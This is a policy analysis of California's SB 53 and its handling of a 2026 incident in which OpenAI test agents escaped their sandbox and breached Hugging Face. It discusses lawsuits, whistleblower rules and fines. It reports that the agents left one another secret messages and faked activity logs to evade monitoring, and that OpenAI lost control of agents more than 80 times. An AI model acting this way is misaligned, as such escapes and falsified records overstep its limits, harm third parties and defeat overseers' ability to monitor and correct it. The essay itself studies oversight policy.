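| Access to a model's weights, or their theft or alteration | Death or injury | No reported injury |
| Loss of control over a model | Death or injury | OpenAI lost control, but nobody was reported hurt |
| A catastrophic risk that materializes | Harm on the scale of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | Far smaller |
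| A model that deceives its developer to evade controls or monitoring | Happens outside a test designed to provoke the deception, and shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Open to argument |

Soon after the breach, Arnold and Llerena (2026) examined the conditions for the deception category in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. They thought the breach might have met one or more of the conditions, but found it much less clear that it had met all of them.

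They were unsure about deception because nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. In late August, METR and Redwood Research, another AI research organization, published an investigation that provided better evidence. According to Mission Local, they found that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. A model that falsifies the records its developer uses to monitor it seems to fit the statute's description well. Snow had testified more than two weeks before the investigation was published, so his statement may not have taken these findings into account.

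SB 53's condition about testing excludes only an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior," meaning the deception. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, and as far as Arnold and Llerena knew, it hadn't planned for an attack on a real company. Their view that the breach arguably meets this condition is closer to the text than KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, which states that SB 53 expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

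They considered the remaining condition, an increase in catastrophic risk, the hardest to satisfy. The breach caused limited financial harm and no physical injury, far short of the mass casualties or billion-dollar damage in the statute. But the law's list of catastrophic risks includes serious autonomous cyberattacks and models that evade human control, and this incident involved an autonomous attack and an escape. A lawyer could reasonably argue that it made a much larger attack look more likely. The emergency office's conclusion is defensible, but the evidence published in August weakened the case for it.

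The wording also requires OpenAI's own lawyers to judge whether an event shows increased catastrophic risk before the state has any information about it. Arnold and Llerena object that reports are meant to give officials the facts they need to make that judgment.

The New York and Illinois laws use the same definition of a critical safety incident, so it would be equally unclear whether the breach qualified under them. Neither law was in force in July. If a similar breach happened in February 2027, a developer would face the same question in three states and have only 72 hours to resolve it in two of them. New York's office might be able to close the gap by rule, while California's Legislature would have to amend the statute.

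Even a mandatory report might have given the state very little information, since the form requires little more than a date and a short description. It wouldn't show whether OpenAI had missed earlier warnings or how well it had secured the test. The separate summaries of risk from internal use might contain more, but the statute, as published by Counsel Stack, restricts them to personnel with a specific need to know. California may therefore have learned more about the breach than the public can tell.

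### What the voluntary disclosure shows

OpenAI published its account although the state didn't require one. This gives some support to critics who expect developers to disclose serious incidents without a law. OpenAI also disclosed a separate escape by another unreleased model the day before, as KQED reported. It told Bloomberg that it had contacted law enforcement. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar incidents of their own within days.

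But Hugging Face had announced the attack before OpenAI did and, according to the state's later lawsuit, had told OpenAI about it. OpenAI therefore had much less to gain from silence than a company whose victim had noticed nothing.

The voluntary disclosures were also incomplete. In early September, Reuters connected OpenAI to a previously undisclosed incident in May, in which agents hijacked a German website. The investigation by METR and Redwood Research covered only June 26 to July 13, although OpenAI acknowledged that it had detected irregular activity in May. At OpenAI's request, the investigators agreed not to examine how well its safeguards and response had worked. Calvin praised their work but noted that it included little about OpenAI's organizational failures.

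A voluntary system also tends to put candid companies at a disadvantage. Arnold and Llerena warned in July that companies that offer information would face more scrutiny than companies that cooperate less. By November, OpenAI had published more about its failures than the law required and was defending itself in court. A developer that had not disclosed a similar escape would have avoided the publicity and the lawsuit, at least until someone discovered it. A broader reporting rule would reduce this disadvantage because that developer would have to report too.

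Such a rule need not cost much. Suppose a developer had to report 80 incidents in a year, and each report took 20 hours of staff time at $200 an hour. The total would be

80 × 20 × $200 = $320,000.

For a company with $500 million in revenue, that is about 0.06% of revenue, and it is a smaller share for the companies that have had these incidents. Arnold and Llerena suggest ways to reduce the cost further, such as periodic reports for less urgent events, or a brief notice at first and a full report once the developer has dealt with the problem.

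### OpenAI's request to strengthen SB 53

Rebecca Bauer-Kahan chairs the Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, which is responsible for SB 53. At the August hearing, seven months after the law took effect, she said, "It's unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53." Her remark is not evidence that anyone broke the law.

On August 21, OpenAI became the first major AI developer to ask California to toughen the act, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. The company wanted the law to require monitoring of frontier models during training and evaluation, and stronger cybersecurity throughout development. The monitoring would look for conduct that could get past another organization's security controls and "compromise the third party's confidential information."

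OpenAI's definition would cover the Hugging Face breach, but not every incident from that year. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), a lawsuit that four nonprofits filed against five leading developers, lists several others. The definition would cover unauthorized access to an Australian government healthcare database. It would not cover a false report that an AI model sent to the Philadelphia police, because the model took no confidential information. It might cover a third incident, in which a model got around a paywall to reach Georgia's vote counts, but it is debatable whether data for sale counts as confidential.

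Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that OpenAI publicly said its new safeguards had required "substantial engineering work" and caused "great cost and delays to frontier research." The company would therefore have been asking the state to impose on competitors a cost it was already paying, which is why one executive saw the proposal as a barrier to entry. Calvin still welcomed the request because he thought it would help to have OpenAI itself tell policymakers that a model can be dangerous before its release.

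The request came in the last days of the legislative session, and no such amendment appears to have passed. On September 18, Governor Newsom instead ordered his agencies to develop new safety plans that revived parts of SB 1047 (CalMatters, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). Two months later, he announced his proposals for 2027 (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). In December, lawmakers still wanted to review the original act (Lost Coast Outpost, *What Counts as Catastrophic Risk?*, 2026).

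Some supporters of SB 1047 believe the vetoed bill would have handled the breach better. Senator Wiener told Mission Local that it would have covered the incident, and Calvin said the state could already have been setting up mandatory audits. Wiener wrote the bill and was running for Congress at the time, so he had reasons to feel vindicated. In July he had told KQED he still considered SB 53 strong. Representatives Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna said they didn't regret opposing SB 1047, and Khanna still preferred federal regulation.

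An annual audit might have found weaknesses in OpenAI's test environment, but it might also have taken place before the company built that environment. The stronger argument for SB 1047 is that, after the incident, an auditor with a legal right to see the records would not have had to accept OpenAI's limits on what to investigate.

### The attorney general's investigation and lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had been adding AI specialists to his office since at least February, when he described an "AI oversight, accountability and regulation program" in The Star's *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026). In September he announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face breach. His office served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of that month and said it was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with state law, according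 to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI on November 16. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names two laws in its heading, the Unfair Competition Law and the state's public nuisance statute. Both are much older than SB 53 and apply to businesses of every kind. Lecher (2026) explains in *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* that the Unfair Competition Law targets unfair, unlawful or fraudulent practices. Breaking another statute can count as an unlawful practice, so a violation of SB 53 could support the claim, but Bonta can also win without proving one.

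He alleges that OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous, missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped, and misled the public about its precautions. He also alleges that the company "failed to comply with its own internal policies." SB 53 prohibits something similar, but it covers only the policies in a developer's published framework.

Bonta writes in the complaint that OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. He says the company wouldn't provide detailed information about all of these incidents and answered his subpoenas mainly with public material, blog posts and redacted messages.

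OpenAI disputes this account. A spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the lawsuit singles out the company for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He said OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and cooperated with Bonta's office. The objection to being singled out has some merit, since Anthropic and Meta also disclosed escapes, but it is not a defense to the claim that OpenAI misled people about its own precautions.

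Bonta wants a judge to order changes in how OpenAI works, impose civil penalties and make the company give up any profits from the practices he challenges. In early December the case was less than three weeks old, and no court had ruled on his claims.

Officials in states without frontier laws also pursued OpenAI. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed the company in August under the state's deceptive trade practices act. Pennsylvania's attorney general joined a coalition of 15 states, as the office describes in *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* also mentions reports that a Federal Trade Commission inquiry would likely escalate.

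These cases support premise 4, because states can evidently investigate an AI developer without a frontier law. But to bring a deception claim under consumer protection law, a state needs a public promise to compare with the company's conduct. The frameworks required by SB 53 contain such promises. If Bonta could use OpenAI's framework as evidence, SB 53 would have helped him even without a fine under the act itself.

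### Reports, fines and whistleblowers

California had published no count of incident reports by early December. The first annual report to the Legislature is due January 1, 2027, according to the California Office of Emergency Services' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in the state's list of required reports. No fine under SB 53 had become public either. The attorney general has to seek these fines in court, so the state couldn't easily impose one in secret.

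A low number in the January report could mean that developers had few serious incidents, that they failed to report some, or that the definition excluded most serious incidents. OpenAI alone had 80 losses of control, so if the state received only a handful of reports from all developers combined, the narrow definition would be the most likely reason.

The whistleblower rules have a similar limit. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments reduced the number of people who qualify and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. If an engineer on a product team had noticed strange activity by OpenAI's agents in May, she might not have qualified, because the law protects only employees whose job includes handling the risk of such incidents. An employee on the safety team would have qualified, but unless a rule had been broken,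 she would have needed reason to believe that the danger was catastrophic. The same high standard that excused OpenAI from reporting the breach could therefore have discouraged its staff from reporting it.

No employee is publicly known to have used these protections in 2026, though some may have used them privately, since the law requires large developers to accept anonymous reports. More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed a public letter calling for slower development, and an Anthropic researcher resigned in September over safety concerns, according to Mission Local. The letter is poor evidence about whether the law's reporting channels work, because its signers were not relying on a confidential channel.

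Investigators can also unintentionally make employees more cautious about raising safety concerns. Alabama subpoenaed OpenAI for the names of everyone at the company who had raised one, according to The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI*. An anonymous channel like the one California requires gives employees some protection, because the company doesn't collect their names and so can't hand them over.

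### How much the fines can deter

A fine deters a company only if the expected penalty exceeds what the company gains by breaking the rule. If p is the chance that the state detects and successfully punishes a violation, and n is the number of violations a court finds, the largest expected fine under SB 53 is

p × n × $1 million.

With a one-in-four chance of punishment and a single violation, the expected fine is $250,000, less than the $400,000 assumed earlier as the annual cost of one safety specialist. A developer that cared only about the fine would save money by leaving the job unfilled. If a court counted 30 violations, the expected fine would rise to $7.5 million. No court has yet had to count violations, so nobody knows how one would do it.

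OpenAI accepted far larger costs after the breach. It paused training for two weeks, and its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in late August. The 25,000-chip cluster in the earlier example rents for $50,000 an hour, so leaving it idle for two weeks would cost about $17 million, or 17 times the maximum fine for one violation, though OpenAI may have used its chips for other work. Fear of a fine under SB 53 is still unlikely to explain the pause, particularly since state officials had told legislators that the breach wasn't reportable. Alarm inside the company, pressure from customers and the threat of other lawsuits are more plausible reasons.

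The breach does not show that SB 53 prevents nothing. The act doesn't prohibit dangerous tests, and an escape stopped by a framework would not appear in a count of incidents. There is no baseline for the 80 losses of control, because nobody has published how many tests OpenAI ran or how often its agents escaped before the law took effect. Developers also looked much harder for such incidents after July than before. A higher count in 2026 could reflect more capable models, weaker safeguards or a more thorough search.
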